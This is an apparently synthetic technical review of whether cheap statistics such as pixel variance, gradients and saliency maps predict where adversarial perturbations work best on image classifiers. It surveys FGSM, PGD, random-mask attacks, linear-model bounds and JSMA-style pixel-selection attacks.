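# Do feature variance and pixel importance predict where adversarial perturbations work best on deep image models?

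## What is being predicted, and from which statistics

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an image that makes a classification model give a wrong answer. The change can be too faint for a person to see. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made the image classifier Inception v3 misclassify pictures by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, the smallest change an 8-bit image can record.

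An attacker usually finds an adversarial perturbation by adjusting the image until the model's answer changes. The question is whether someone, given one image and a limit on how much may change, can identify the pixels most vulnerable to attack without running the attack. The candidate predictors are statistics that take little computation, such as how much a pixel varies or how steeply the model's output responds to changes in it.

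Researchers have often assumed that adversarial perturbations work best on important pixels. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, mapped the gradient of a model's output with respect to each pixel and interpreted large values as marking the pixels where the smallest change affects the output most. *Discriminator-Free Generative Adversarial Attack* (2021) assumes that perturbing regions relevant to the label makes an attack more effective. But in *Analysis of Deep Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019), the perturbations from an iterative gradient attack looked random compared with the saliency maps, which score each pixel's importance. The paper attributes this to the attack limiting the size of the change at each pixel but not the number of pixels changed. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties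 of image classifiers*, found that attacks changing few pixels did land on meaningful parts of the image, though the correlation was only qualitative. How well pixel importance predicts the location of perturbations therefore depends largely on how the attack limits the change.

### The size of a change

An image reaches the model as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels with three colour values each, so 150,528 numbers, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A perturbation δ is a list of the same length, added to the image. Three norms are in common use for its size:

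- ℓ0 counts the entries that change.
- ℓ2 is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes.
- ℓ∞ is the largest single change.

For δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0) the ℓ0 norm is 2, the ℓ2 norm is 0.05 and the ℓ∞ norm is 0.04. On a real image the three come apart much further:

| Change to a 224 × 224 colour image | ℓ0 (in pixels) | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour value goes from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
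| Every colour value of 100 pixels shifts by 0.1 | 100 | 1.73 | 0.1 |
| Every colour value in the image shifts by 8/255 | 50,176 | 12.2 | 0.031 |

The single altered colour value is the smallest change in the table by ℓ0 and the largest by ℓ∞. Carlini and Wagner decline to say which norm is best and note that none perfectly measures what people perceive.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm the perturbation may have. An ℓ0 budget limits how many pixels may change, so the attacker's main task is choosing them. Under an ℓ2 budget, a large change to one pixel leaves less for the others. Under an ℓ∞ budget, every pixel may change by up to ε regardless of the others, so the attacker has to choose where to attack only if the attack is restricted to a subset of pixels.

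Counts also need a stated unit. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once, however many of its three values change. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) instead drew individual colour values at random. Three hundred colour values can belong to anywhere from 100 to 300 pixels, so a comparison at "equal pixel count" can be wrong simply because the units differ.

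### FGSM and PGD

Both of the standard gradient attacks use the loss, the number that training drives down. For a classifier this is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step uphill on the loss:

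$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and y for the correct label. FGSM moves every value with a non-zero gradient up or down by exactly ε. Because the perturbation is the same size nearly everywhere, its size cannot be used to rank locations. This alone may explain why the perturbations in the depth-estimation work look random.

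Goodfellow and colleagues explained the method's success with a linear model. If the output is a weighted sum of n inputs and the weights have average magnitude m, a sign step of size ε shifts the output by εmn, so tiny changes to the inputs add up when n is large.

By the same argument, attackable pixels are easiest to predict in a linear model, where gradient size perfectly ranks the inputs by how much each can shift the output. For example, four inputs with weights 0.5, −0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 can shift the output by 0.05, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01, or 0.10 together. An attacker who can change only one input does best with the largest weight, which shifts the output by 0.05, compared with an average of 0.025 for a random choice. The norm determines how much of the full attack's effect the top few inputs can achieve. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, the full attack shifts the output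 by only 0.06, while the best single input still shifts it by 0.05. It is unclear how much of this holds in a deep network, where the gradient changes as the image changes.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with that change by recomputing the gradient after each small step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the rule as

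$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

where α is the step size, S the set of allowed perturbations and Π the projection back into that set. For an ℓ∞ budget, projecting means clipping each value to within ε of where it began. An attacker often starts from a random point inside the budget and repeats the run several times. For ℓ2 attacks the step commonly uses the gradient divided by its ℓ2 length in place of its sign, as in *Efficient Project Gradient Descent for Ensemble Adversarial Attack* (2019). A masked attack sets the step to zero outside a chosen set of pixels and otherwise proceeds in the same way. PGD has aged well: *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack for testing defences.

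Mądry and colleagues also restarted PGD up to 100,000 times around single images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). The runs ended at very similar losses, but the perturbations were about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, at angles close to 90 degrees. One image therefore has many different perturbations of nearly equal strength, and a map from one run shows only one of them. This complicates predicting attackable pixels from a clean image. Some perturbations also pointed against the gradient at the original image, and agreement with that gradient weakened as the perturbation budget grew.

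### Three things called variance

"Feature variance" can mean at least three quantities, which may give different results. None of them depends on the model, so they take little compute, but this also gives some reason to doubt them as predictors.

Dataset variance compares images with one another. For pixel i in a dataset of N images it is

$$v_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big(x_i^{(k)} - \bar{x}_i\big)^2$$

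with $\bar{x}_i$ the pixel's average over the dataset. The result is one map for the whole dataset, so it ranks the pixels of every image in the same order. The calculation also works for principal components, which are whole-image patterns ordered by how much of the dataset's variation each one accounts for. A component is a direction in which all pixels may move together, and a high-variance component does not pick out a place in the image.

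Local variance is the variance of the brightness values in a small window, say 3 by 3, around each pixel of a single image. It is 0 for a window of uniform grey and about 0.01 for a checkerboard of 0.4 and 0.6. A patch of clear sky has almost no local variance, but its pixels may have high dataset variance if other images show buildings or faces in the same place.

The attack in *MediaEval 2019* (2019) uses a blurred edge map, which is closely related to local variance, to find flat areas and avoid changing them. It also uses a "saliency" map, which predicts where people look, to keep the perturbation away from those places. This saliency is based on human gaze and contains no information about the attacked model's gradient. Hiding a perturbation from viewers is also a different aim from making it effective.

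Band variance is computed for each spatial frequency, the rate at which brightness alternates across the image. One cuts the image into blocks, typically 8 by 8 pixels, and writes each block as a weighted sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. The band variance at a given frequency is the variance of that pattern's weight, or coefficient, across all the blocks. Because band variance ranks frequencies rather than pixels, testing it requires an attack restricted to certain frequency bands.

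### Importance scores, and what they differentiate

Pixel importance scores depend on the model, but most come from research on explaining classifiers to people, so a score that explains a prediction well may not show where a perturbation would be most effective.

A classifier computes a raw score S_c for each class c, also known as a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities p_c that add up to 1. The plain gradient of Simonyan and colleagues is the derivative of one raw class score with respect to each colour value. They take its absolute size and keep the largest of the three colours at each pixel. FGSM and PGD differentiate the loss, and the two gradients can rank pixels differently. For cross-entropy,

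$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{c \neq y} p_c\,\big(\nabla_x S_c - \nabla_x S_y\big)$$

so the loss gradient depends on how a pixel moves the rival classes relative to the correct one. Suppose that brightening pixel A raises the scores for "cat" and "dog" by 5 each per unit of change, while brightening pixel B raises "cat" by 1 and lowers "dog" by 2. On an image of a cat the plain gradient ranks A far above B. But A leaves the gap between the two classes untouched, and B moves it by 3. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, prove the general point that an input which raises all class scores equally has no effect on the softmax output.

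Gradient times input multiplies the class-score gradient at a pixel by the pixel's own value. Shrikumar and colleagues describe the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero, but an attacker with a budget of 8/255 cannot set most pixels to zero. A black pixel with value 0 also always scores 0, even when brightening it slightly would greatly disrupt the model's prediction.

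SmoothGrad, from Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, averages the class-score gradient over n noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_x S_c(x + \eta_j), \qquad \eta_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an image because raw gradients fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the brightness range and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They judged the maps by eye because they had no ground truth. An attack budget of 8/255 is about 3 per cent of the range, so SmoothGrad describes a much wider neighbourhood than the attack uses. Whether that helps or hurts prediction has to be tested. The averaging works equally well on the loss, and *Fooling Object Detectors* (2021) uses that version to choose which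 pixels to attack, with a limit of 2 per cent of the image.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a straight line from a baseline image x′, usually all black, to the actual image:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + a(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,da$$

The integrated gradients method differentiates the network's output F, which lies between 0 and 1 and is usually the softmax probability of a class, rather than the loss or a raw score. The attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′), where x′ is the baseline input. Sundararajan and colleagues argue for the method with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the plain gradient is 0, while integrated gradients give the input a score of 1. The score of 1 is surely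 the better explanation of the output, but the gradient of 0 correctly predicts the effect of a small attack, because moving x from 2 to 1.97 doesn't change the output.

*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits the integrated gradients formula into two factors, the distance from the baseline and the accumulated gradient. With a black baseline, the distance factor is larger for bright pixels and 0 for black ones, so black pixels score 0.

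Class activation maps are coarser. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) describes networks that average each feature map of the last convolutional layer (a grid showing where the network detects some pattern) and combine the averages into class scores. The map for class c at grid position (i, j) is the sum of all feature maps there, each weighted by its contribution to that class:

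$$\text{CAM}_c(i,j) = \sum_k w_k^c\, f_k(i,j)$$

Class activation mapping takes no derivative. *Grad-CAM* (2016) extends the idea to other convolutional networks by using gradients of a class logit at the last convolutional layer. If that layer has a 7 by 7 grid over a 224 by 224 image, each cell covers 1,024 pixels, so the map can identify a region but cannot rank the pixels inside it.

### What would count as prediction

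One acceptable standard is a rank correlation with measured sensitivity. The experimenter attacks one pixel at a time with the same budget and records how far the margin shrinks. The margin is the gap between the model's score for its current answer and its score for the nearest rival. The experimenter then ranks the pixels by how much the margin shrank and compares this ranking with the heuristic's. Spearman's coefficient is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. If a heuristic orders four pixels correctly except for swapping the top two, the coefficient is 0.8.

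The measurement has to come from real attacks, because a correlation between two clean-image gradients doesn't show how much damage a perturbation causes. It takes a lot of computation, with 50,176 attacks for a single 224 by 224 image, and it tests pixels separately although an attack changes them together.

The other standard is whether a masked attack guided by the heuristic beats a random control. The experimenter runs PGD on only the k pixels that the heuristic ranks highest, then on only k pixels drawn at random, preferably over several draws. Both attacks use the same images, norm, budget and number of steps. The difference in their success rates measures how much the heuristic helps. This tests whether perturbing the chosen pixels is enough to change the model's answer, rather than how sensitive the model is to each pixel.

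Without the control, a high success rate on salient pixels is very weak evidence that the ranking predicts where attacks work. In the four-input example, changing a single input could shift the output by 0.05, 0.03, 0.01 or 0.01, depending on the input. If the model changes its answer after a shift of 0.04, attacking the top-ranked input succeeds and attacking a random one succeeds a quarter of the time, so the ranking helps. If a shift of 0.008 is enough, attacking any input succeeds and the ranking makes no difference. Testing only the top-ranked input would show complete success in both cases.

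*CAMERAS* (2021) restricted PGD to the regions that its saliency method marks as important, with an ℓ∞ budget of 12/255. The attack kept its fooling ratio, and the perturbation was much harder to see. This comparison with an unmasked attack shows that perturbing the full image was unnecessary, but it does not test whether a random mask of the same size would have worked as well. That is possible, because Godfrey and colleagues found that attacks confined to random masks become much less effective only when the masks are small.

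Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a related test from the explanation literature, which randomly varies the intensities of the top k pixels and measures the drop in the model's score. They object that the score may drop simply because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data.

The control must also be an attack optimised for its own location. Random noise is unsuitable because zero-mean noise has an expected effect of zero along any fixed direction, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out. Moving a finished perturbation elsewhere is also a weak control. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) describes such a test, which applies the change found for one pixel to a random pixel of the same image. The attack might have succeeded at the random pixel with a change optimised for it, so a failure there could be due to the location, the borrowed change, or both.

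Godfrey and colleagues' success rate counts every image that the model gets wrong after the attack, including those it got wrong beforehand. A model with 20 per cent error on clean images would therefore have a "success rate" of 20 per cent at a budget of zero, with either the heuristic or the random mask.

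## Attacks on randomly chosen pixels

The better an attack works on randomly chosen pixels, the harder the random control is to beat. Godfrey and colleagues measured how well such attacks work on three image classifiers. They were interested in systems where an attacker controls only part of the input, such as one sensor among several, but their results also give a baseline for masked attacks in general.

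For each image, the attack ran 16 steps of PGD on only a randomly chosen set of colour values. The experiments varied the perturbation budget and the number of free values (the values that the attack may change), using ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets. The models were a small convolutional network for MNIST, a ResNet-9 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. ResNets are a common family of convolutional networks, and the number in each name is its number of layers. The ImageNet experiments covered 10,000 images at eight budgets and eight set sizes.

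### How success depends on the number of free values

The success rate fell markedly only when the attack could change fewer than about 10 per cent of the colour values, which is about 15,000 values in a 224 by 224 image.

Godfrey and colleagues also found that the curves of success against budget had nearly the same shape at every set size, and differed only in how far they stretched along the budget axis. With d free values out of n, the success rate was close to

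$$\text{success}(d, \varepsilon) \approx g\!\left(\varepsilon\left(\tfrac{d}{n}\right)^{1/q}\right), \qquad \tfrac{1}{p} + \tfrac{1}{q} = 1$$

where p is the index of the norm that limits the perturbation and g is a curve that depends on the model and the dataset. For ℓ∞ budgets q is 1, and for ℓ2 budgets q is 2. An ℓ∞ attack on a random 10 per cent of the values with a budget of 8/255 should therefore succeed about as often as an attack on the whole image with 0.8/255. Under ℓ2 the loss is smaller, because the effective budget shrinks by a factor of 3.2 instead of 10.

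The 10 per cent figure therefore depends on the size of the perturbation budget, since larger changes can make up for changing fewer values. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) cites an attack called SimBA that succeeded on ImageNet with a probability above 98.6 per cent while changing as few as 1,665 randomly sampled values, about 1.1 per cent of the image. SimBA has an advantage over PGD on a fixed random set, though, because it queries the model as it goes and can drop changes that don't help.

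The experiment's success rate includes the roughly 27 per cent of clean images that the ResNet-50 already misclassified, so a reported rate of 40 per cent would mean that the attack succeeded on only about 18 per cent of the rest. Godfrey and colleagues also drew only one random set of pixels per image and averaged over images, so their results don't show how much success varies between sets on the same image. That variation would be the most direct evidence that location matters.

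The attack may be somewhat weak under ℓ∞. When a value exceeds the budget, the formula in the paper rescales the whole perturbation, which also shrinks values that were already within the limit. Standard PGD clips each value separately. Godfrey and colleagues did, however, choose step sizes carefully, after finding that some standard choices left the perturbation well short of its budget. Anyone who compares masks of different sizes needs to check for the same problem.

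On MNIST, replacing the random pixels with random whole-image patterns, under an ℓ2 budget, gave similar results. The number of independent directions the attacker can use seems to matter more than whether those directions are single pixels.

### Why a linear model gives the same rule

Godfrey and colleagues derive the rule from a linear model with two classes. The model's score is w·x + b, and its sign decides the class. The margin m is the absolute value of the score. Suppose the attacker may change only the inputs in a set S, and write w_S for the weights of those inputs. A perturbation δ shifts the score by the sum of w_iδ_i over S, and Hölder's inequality limits that shift:

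$$\Big|\sum_{i \in S} w_i \delta_i\Big| \le \|w_S\|_q \, \|\delta\|_p$$

Some perturbation always reaches this limit. The answer flips once the shift equals the margin, so the smallest budget that suffices is

$$\varepsilon_{\min}(S) = \frac{m}{\|w_S\|_q}$$

Under ℓ∞, the denominator is the sum of the free weights' magnitudes, and the best attack moves every free input by the full ε. Under ℓ2, it is the Euclidean length of the free weights, and the best attack moves each free input in proportion to its weight. Under ℓ1, it is the largest of the free weights' magnitudes, and the best attack changes only the input with that weight, by the full ε.

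Take four inputs with weights (4, 2, 1, 1) and a margin of 2. The smallest budgets are:

| Free inputs | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.5 |
| First two | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| First alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Last alone | 2 | 2 | 2 |

An attack that can change all inputs needs an ℓ∞ budget of 2/(4 + 2 + 1 + 1) = 0.25. An attack that can change only the first input needs 0.5. Using only the last input would require a change of 2, which is impossible because pixel values run from 0 to 1.

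On average, a random set of d inputs contains a fraction d/n of the sum of |w_i|^q over all inputs. Taking the q-th root gives the factor (d/n)^(1/q) seen in the experiments. The root of an average is not exactly the average of the roots, but the difference is negligible when thousands of values are free to change. In the four-input example, the six possible pairs have an average summed weight of 4, half of the total, although individual pairs range from 2 to 6. Random sets vary far less in a real image. If the 150,528 weights follow a Gaussian distribution, the summed magnitude of a random 5 per cent typically lies within 1 per cent of its expected value. Random masks of that size are therefore all about equally mediocre.

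Other work supports the linear picture. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) had already studied the smallest perturbation that causes misclassification inside a randomly chosen subspace, and Godfrey and colleagues note that its theorems give the same square-root scaling for ℓ2. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) found a one-to-one empirical relationship between a network's average gradient norm and its vulnerability, which is what the formula predicts if the gradient replaces w. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) varied the resolution of the same images and found that attacks needed less distortion at higher resolutions across many architectures. That fits the idea that more free inputs make an attack easier, although they changed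 the size of the image and never restricted the attack to part of it.

The scaling rule describes averages over random sets of pixels, so these results don't show that a network's gradient ranks individual pixels correctly. The rule could hold even in a network whose gradient on the clean image is a poor guide to which pixels matter.

### The exception for ℓ1 budgets

For p = 1, q is infinite and the factor (d/n)^(1/q) equals 1, so the rule, taken literally, predicts that the number of free values makes no difference. The formula for the smallest budget still holds in the linear model, but it depends on the largest free weight, and a small random set will probably miss the largest weights in the image.

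Assuming Gaussian weights, Godfrey and colleagues estimated that an attack on a random 1 per cent of an ImageNet image needs only about 1.3 times the ℓ1 budget of an attack on the whole image, compared with 10 times under ℓ2 and 100 times under ℓ∞. Correcting for this estimated effect on MNIST worked fairly well for the smallest sets but overcorrected for low to medium sizes.

The ℓ1 results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are harder to trust. Success fell at the largest budgets, which cannot happen with a perfect attack, since a larger budget permits everything that a smaller one does. Godfrey and colleagues suspected their optimiser and tried a version that changes only the value with the largest gradient at each step. It did badly at large budgets and failed on ImageNet, perhaps because 16 steps can change at most 16 values.

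### What a perfect ranking could gain

Godfrey and colleagues tested only random sets, and they point out that carefully chosen subspaces can probably do better. The linear formula gives an idea of how much better. The numbers that follow are this report's own calculations from that formula, not experimental results or figures from Godfrey and colleagues.

Suppose the gradient entries follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0, and an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget takes the top fraction α by magnitude. If these are the entries more than t standard deviations from 0, they account for a share exp(−t²/2) of the summed magnitude. For the top 5 per cent, t is 1.96 and the share is about 14.7 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a random 5 per cent of entries. The budget needed is inversely proportional to the share, so attacking the top 5 per cent takes 5/14.7, or about a third, of the budget needed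 for the random set.

Real gradients may have more extreme values than a Gaussian. If the entries follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, the top fraction α carries α(1 + ln(1/α)) of the total. The top 5 per cent then carry about 20 per cent and need about a quarter of the random set's budget.

The next table gives the ℓ∞ budget for several mask sizes, as a multiple of the budget that an attack on the whole image needs:

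| Share of values free | Random choice | Perfect ranking, Gaussian | Perfect ranking, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 25% | 4 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 10 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| 5% | 20 | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| 1% | 100 | 28 | 18 |

The advantage of ranking grows as the mask shrinks, from a factor of about 1.6 when it covers half the image to 3.6 when it covers 1 per cent in the Gaussian case. The advantage is smaller under ℓ2, where the top 5 per cent of Gaussian entries need about 42 per cent of the random set's budget, compared with 34 per cent under ℓ∞.

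No heuristic can exceed these factors in the linear model, because no other set of the same size has a larger total weight magnitude. A statistic that ignores the model, such as dataset variance, can come close only if it happens to correlate with the size of the weights.

### When a test can separate a heuristic from chance

A factor of three in the budget is a large advantage, but a test may not reveal it. Suppose an ℓ∞ attack on the whole image succeeds at budgets of 0.5/255 and above, and a test uses 8/255, which is 16 times as much. In the linear model, a random mask then succeeds if it covers at least a sixteenth of the values, or 6.3 per cent, while a mask chosen by a perfect ranking of Gaussian weights needs to cover only 1.9 per cent. The test can distinguish the two methods only with masks between these sizes, because both methods succeed with larger masks and fail with smaller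 ones.

A smaller budget shifts this range. At 1/255, twice the minimum, the random mask needs half of the values and the perfect ranking needs 24 per cent. When many pixels can be changed and the budget is large, nearly any selection succeeds, so a fair comparison needs either a small fraction of the pixels or a small budget. Since some images are easier to misclassify than others, it is best to report success over a range of fractions and budgets.

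Nobody seems to have repeated the random-subset experiment in 2025 or 2026, but two studies come near it. Hu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *DDSA*, attacked ResNet-18 classifiers only at pixels that integrated gradients scored highly. On CIFAR-10, PGD with 60 steps succeeded on 99.87 per cent of images when it could change every pixel and on 98.64 per cent when it could change 40 per cent of them. The success rate of FGSM, a weaker attack, fell further, from 84.36 to 76.06 per cent. Hu and colleagues take the small drop under PGD as evidence that the method finds critical pixels. But under the linear model, an attack on a random 40 per cent of pixels needs only 2.5 times the budget of the full attack, so a random mask might have succeeded almost as often. They also tested random pixels, and the guided attack produced a higher loss at every mask size. However, they give no success rates for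 the random masks, and a higher loss need not mean more successes, because an attack can keep raising the loss on an image that the model already gets wrong.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise*, restricted attacks on Inception v3 to a central region of the image. PGD succeeded on every image when the region covered 100 or 75 per cent of the pixels, on 84 per cent when it covered half, and on 36 per cent when it covered a quarter. Success began to fall at a much higher pixel coverage than Godfrey and colleagues saw. The difference could come from the budget of 0.02, the use of one solid block instead of scattered pixels, or the sample of only 50 images.

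With a step of 0.01 and a budget of 0.02, the range between a perturbation's lowest and highest values can at most double after the first step. But Reddy and Gujral report an average increase of 289 per cent for the smallest region, so the attack may not have respected its stated budget. I would not put much weight on the exact percentages.

### Where the linear calculation stops working

Small masks are the best place to compare heuristics, but the linear approximation is least reliable there because an attack on few pixels needs large changes. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) examined an extreme case, in which an attacker may set a handful of pixels to any value. It stopped attacks partway through and compared the gradient's prediction of how each additional pixel would affect the margin with the pixel's actual effect.

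The rank correlation was only 0.11 to 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 models trained to resist attacks, 0.00 on an ordinary CIFAR-10 model and −0.17 on an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50. On one robust ImageNet model, the gradient predicted that changing the top 0.1 per cent of pixels would lower the margin by 0.074 on average, but the margin rose by 0.020. The predicted effects had very heavy tails. Their kurtosis, a measure of how strongly extreme values dominate, ranged from 11 to 410, compared with 9 for the magnitudes of Laplace-distributed entries. In the linear model, such tails would make ranking even more valuable than in the Laplace case, but here many of the extreme predictions were wrong.

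The effects of separate pixels still added up almost perfectly. The combined effect of adding one pixel and removing another correlated at 0.95 or more with the sum of the two separate effects. So a network can be additive across pixels, as the scaling rule requires, even when its gradient poorly predicts the effect of a large change to any one pixel. The gradient should be more reliable for changes of 8/255, and these correlations probably understate its reliability there.

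Curvature may also reduce the gain from choosing pixels well. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found that the boundary between classes near CIFAR-10 images bends more sharply in subspaces built from adversarial directions than in random ones. Their directions spread over the whole image, so the result doesn't apply directly to sets of pixels, but it suggests that the linear formula describes random selections better than well-chosen ones.

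*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* also gives a rough measure of how much an attack loses by ignoring the gradient when choosing locations. The attack it proposes swaps pixels in and out over 10,000 steps and keeps a swap only if the loss improves. In an early version of this attack, choosing locations uniformly at random instead of using the gradient left only 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points more images unbroken on five CIFAR-10 configurations. The pixels that remain after such a search are no longer a random set, because they have been tested against the model. An attacker who can run thousands of trials can therefore make up for most of the benefit of ranking pixels, at least on these small images.

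## The Jacobian saliency attack, which picks pixels by gradient

An attacker with access to a model's gradients can use them to choose which pixels to change. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed what seems to be the first systematic way of using saliency to decide where to perturb an image. Researchers now call it the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, or JSMA. The Jacobian is a table of derivatives that shows how each class score changes when each pixel changes slightly.

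JSMA is a sparse attack, so it tries to change few pixels. It is also targeted, which means that the attacker names the wrong class t that the model should output. To decide which pixels to brighten, the attack gives pixel i the score

$$S_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} < 0 \ \text{ or } \ \displaystyle\sum_{j \neq t} \dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} > 0 \\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\,\Big|\displaystyle\sum_{j \neq t} \dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\Big| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

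where F_j is the model's output for class j. A pixel scores above zero only if brightening it raises the target class and lowers the other classes in total. Reversing the two conditions gives a score for darkening pixels.

Very few pixels meet both conditions on their own, so the attack scores pairs. It adds up the derivatives of the two pixels and applies the same rule to the sums. The full loop is:

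1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
2. Score every pair of available pixels and take the pair with the highest score.
3. Set both pixels to full brightness and remove them from the list.
4. Stop if the model now outputs the target class or the attack has used up its allowance of pixels. Otherwise, return to step 1 with the altered image.

Papernot and colleagues differentiated the logits instead of the softmax probabilities, because the softmax function produced extreme derivatives and less accurate maps.

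### One step on three pixels

Take an image of three black pixels and a model with two classes, A and B. The model gives A a score of 7.8 and B a score of 2, and the attacker wants the answer to be B. The derivatives are:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on B | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Effect on A | 0.5 | −1 | −4 |

Only pixel 2 has a non-zero score by itself. Brightening pixel 1 raises A as well as B, and brightening pixel 3 lowers both. The pairs score as follows:

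| Pair | Effect on B | Effect on A | Saliency score | Reduction in A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | −3.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | −5 | 5 | 6 |

The attack brightens pixels 1 and 3. If the derivatives stay constant, A falls to 4.3 and B rises to 4, so the model still predicts A. Choosing pixels 2 and 3 would have lowered A to 2.8 and raised B to 3, changing the prediction. The product favours pairs that raise B and lower A by similar amounts, but the prediction depends on the sum of the two effects. So even in a linear model, the saliency score can rank pixels differently from their effect on the margin.

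The score also doesn't account for how far a pixel's value can change. A pixel at 0.9 can rise by only 0.1, but it scores the same as a black pixel with the same derivatives. *Stochastic sparse adversarial attacks* (Césaire, Schott and colleagues, 2020) corrects for this by multiplying each derivative by how far the pixel's value can still move.

### Results on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues attacked LeNet, an early convolutional network, on 30,000 MNIST images. They tried to make the network classify each image as each of the nine other digits, changing at most 14.5 per cent of the image's pixels. The attack succeeded in 97.10 per cent of the 270,000 attempts, and the successful attempts changed an average of 4.02 per cent of the pixels, or about 32 of 784. In a smaller test, darkening pixels succeeded only 64.7 per cent of the time.

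These results are now mainly of historical interest because LeNet is tiny by current standards and MNIST is an easy dataset. The experiment also had no random control. There is still some sign that the ranking picks out meaningful places, because the attack produced recognisable digits for the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5 when Papernot and colleagues ran it on a completely black image.

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports a similar figure for MNIST, 4.4 per cent of pixels. It also reports that a variant from *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018), which can brighten or darken pixels and aim for any wrong class, needed only 1.9 per cent, or about 15 pixels. The number of pixels that JSMA changes therefore depends on the attack's rules as well as on the image and the model.

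### FastJSMA and its random baseline

The computation needed to search over pairs of pixels grows quickly with image size, and a 224 by 224 image has about 1.26 billion pairs. *FastJSMA* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Jacobian with two gradients, one for lowering the current class and one for raising the others, and adds them to get a single score for each pixel. It steers the image towards several likely wrong classes in turn and stops as soon as the model gives any wrong answer.

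Gao and colleagues compared it with an untargeted version of JSMA and with random pixels on ResNet-18 models. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes. The attack success rates were:

| Dataset | Pixels changed | Random | JSMA | FastJSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 of 1,024 | 7.55% | 43.79% | 43.98% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 of 1,024 | 15.31% | 43.87% | 45.30% |
| ImageNet | 196 of 50,176 | 2.97% | ran out of memory | 54.89% |

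The gap between random and chosen pixels is huge, but I doubt that location explains all of it. The random baseline took 3 microseconds per image on CIFAR-10, compared with 339 for FastJSMA, so it almost certainly computed no gradient and did not optimise its changes. A proper control would choose pixels at random but still optimise the changes to them. FastJSMA also benefits from repeated attempts. With one attempt per image, its success rate on CIFAR-10 was 35.2 per cent.

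### GreedyPixel and the surrogate's gradient

Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran a fairer comparison in *GreedyPixel*. Their attack is mainly for attackers who can see a model's output scores but not its gradients. The attacker computes the gradient of the margin on a surrogate, another model trained for the same task, and sorts the pixels by the total size of that gradient over the three colours.

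The attack then goes through the list in order, trying all eight combinations of +ε and −ε for each pixel's three colour values on the target model. It keeps the best combination if that shrinks the margin. Each pixel gets the same eight trials under a random order, so comparing the two orders isolates the effect of the order.

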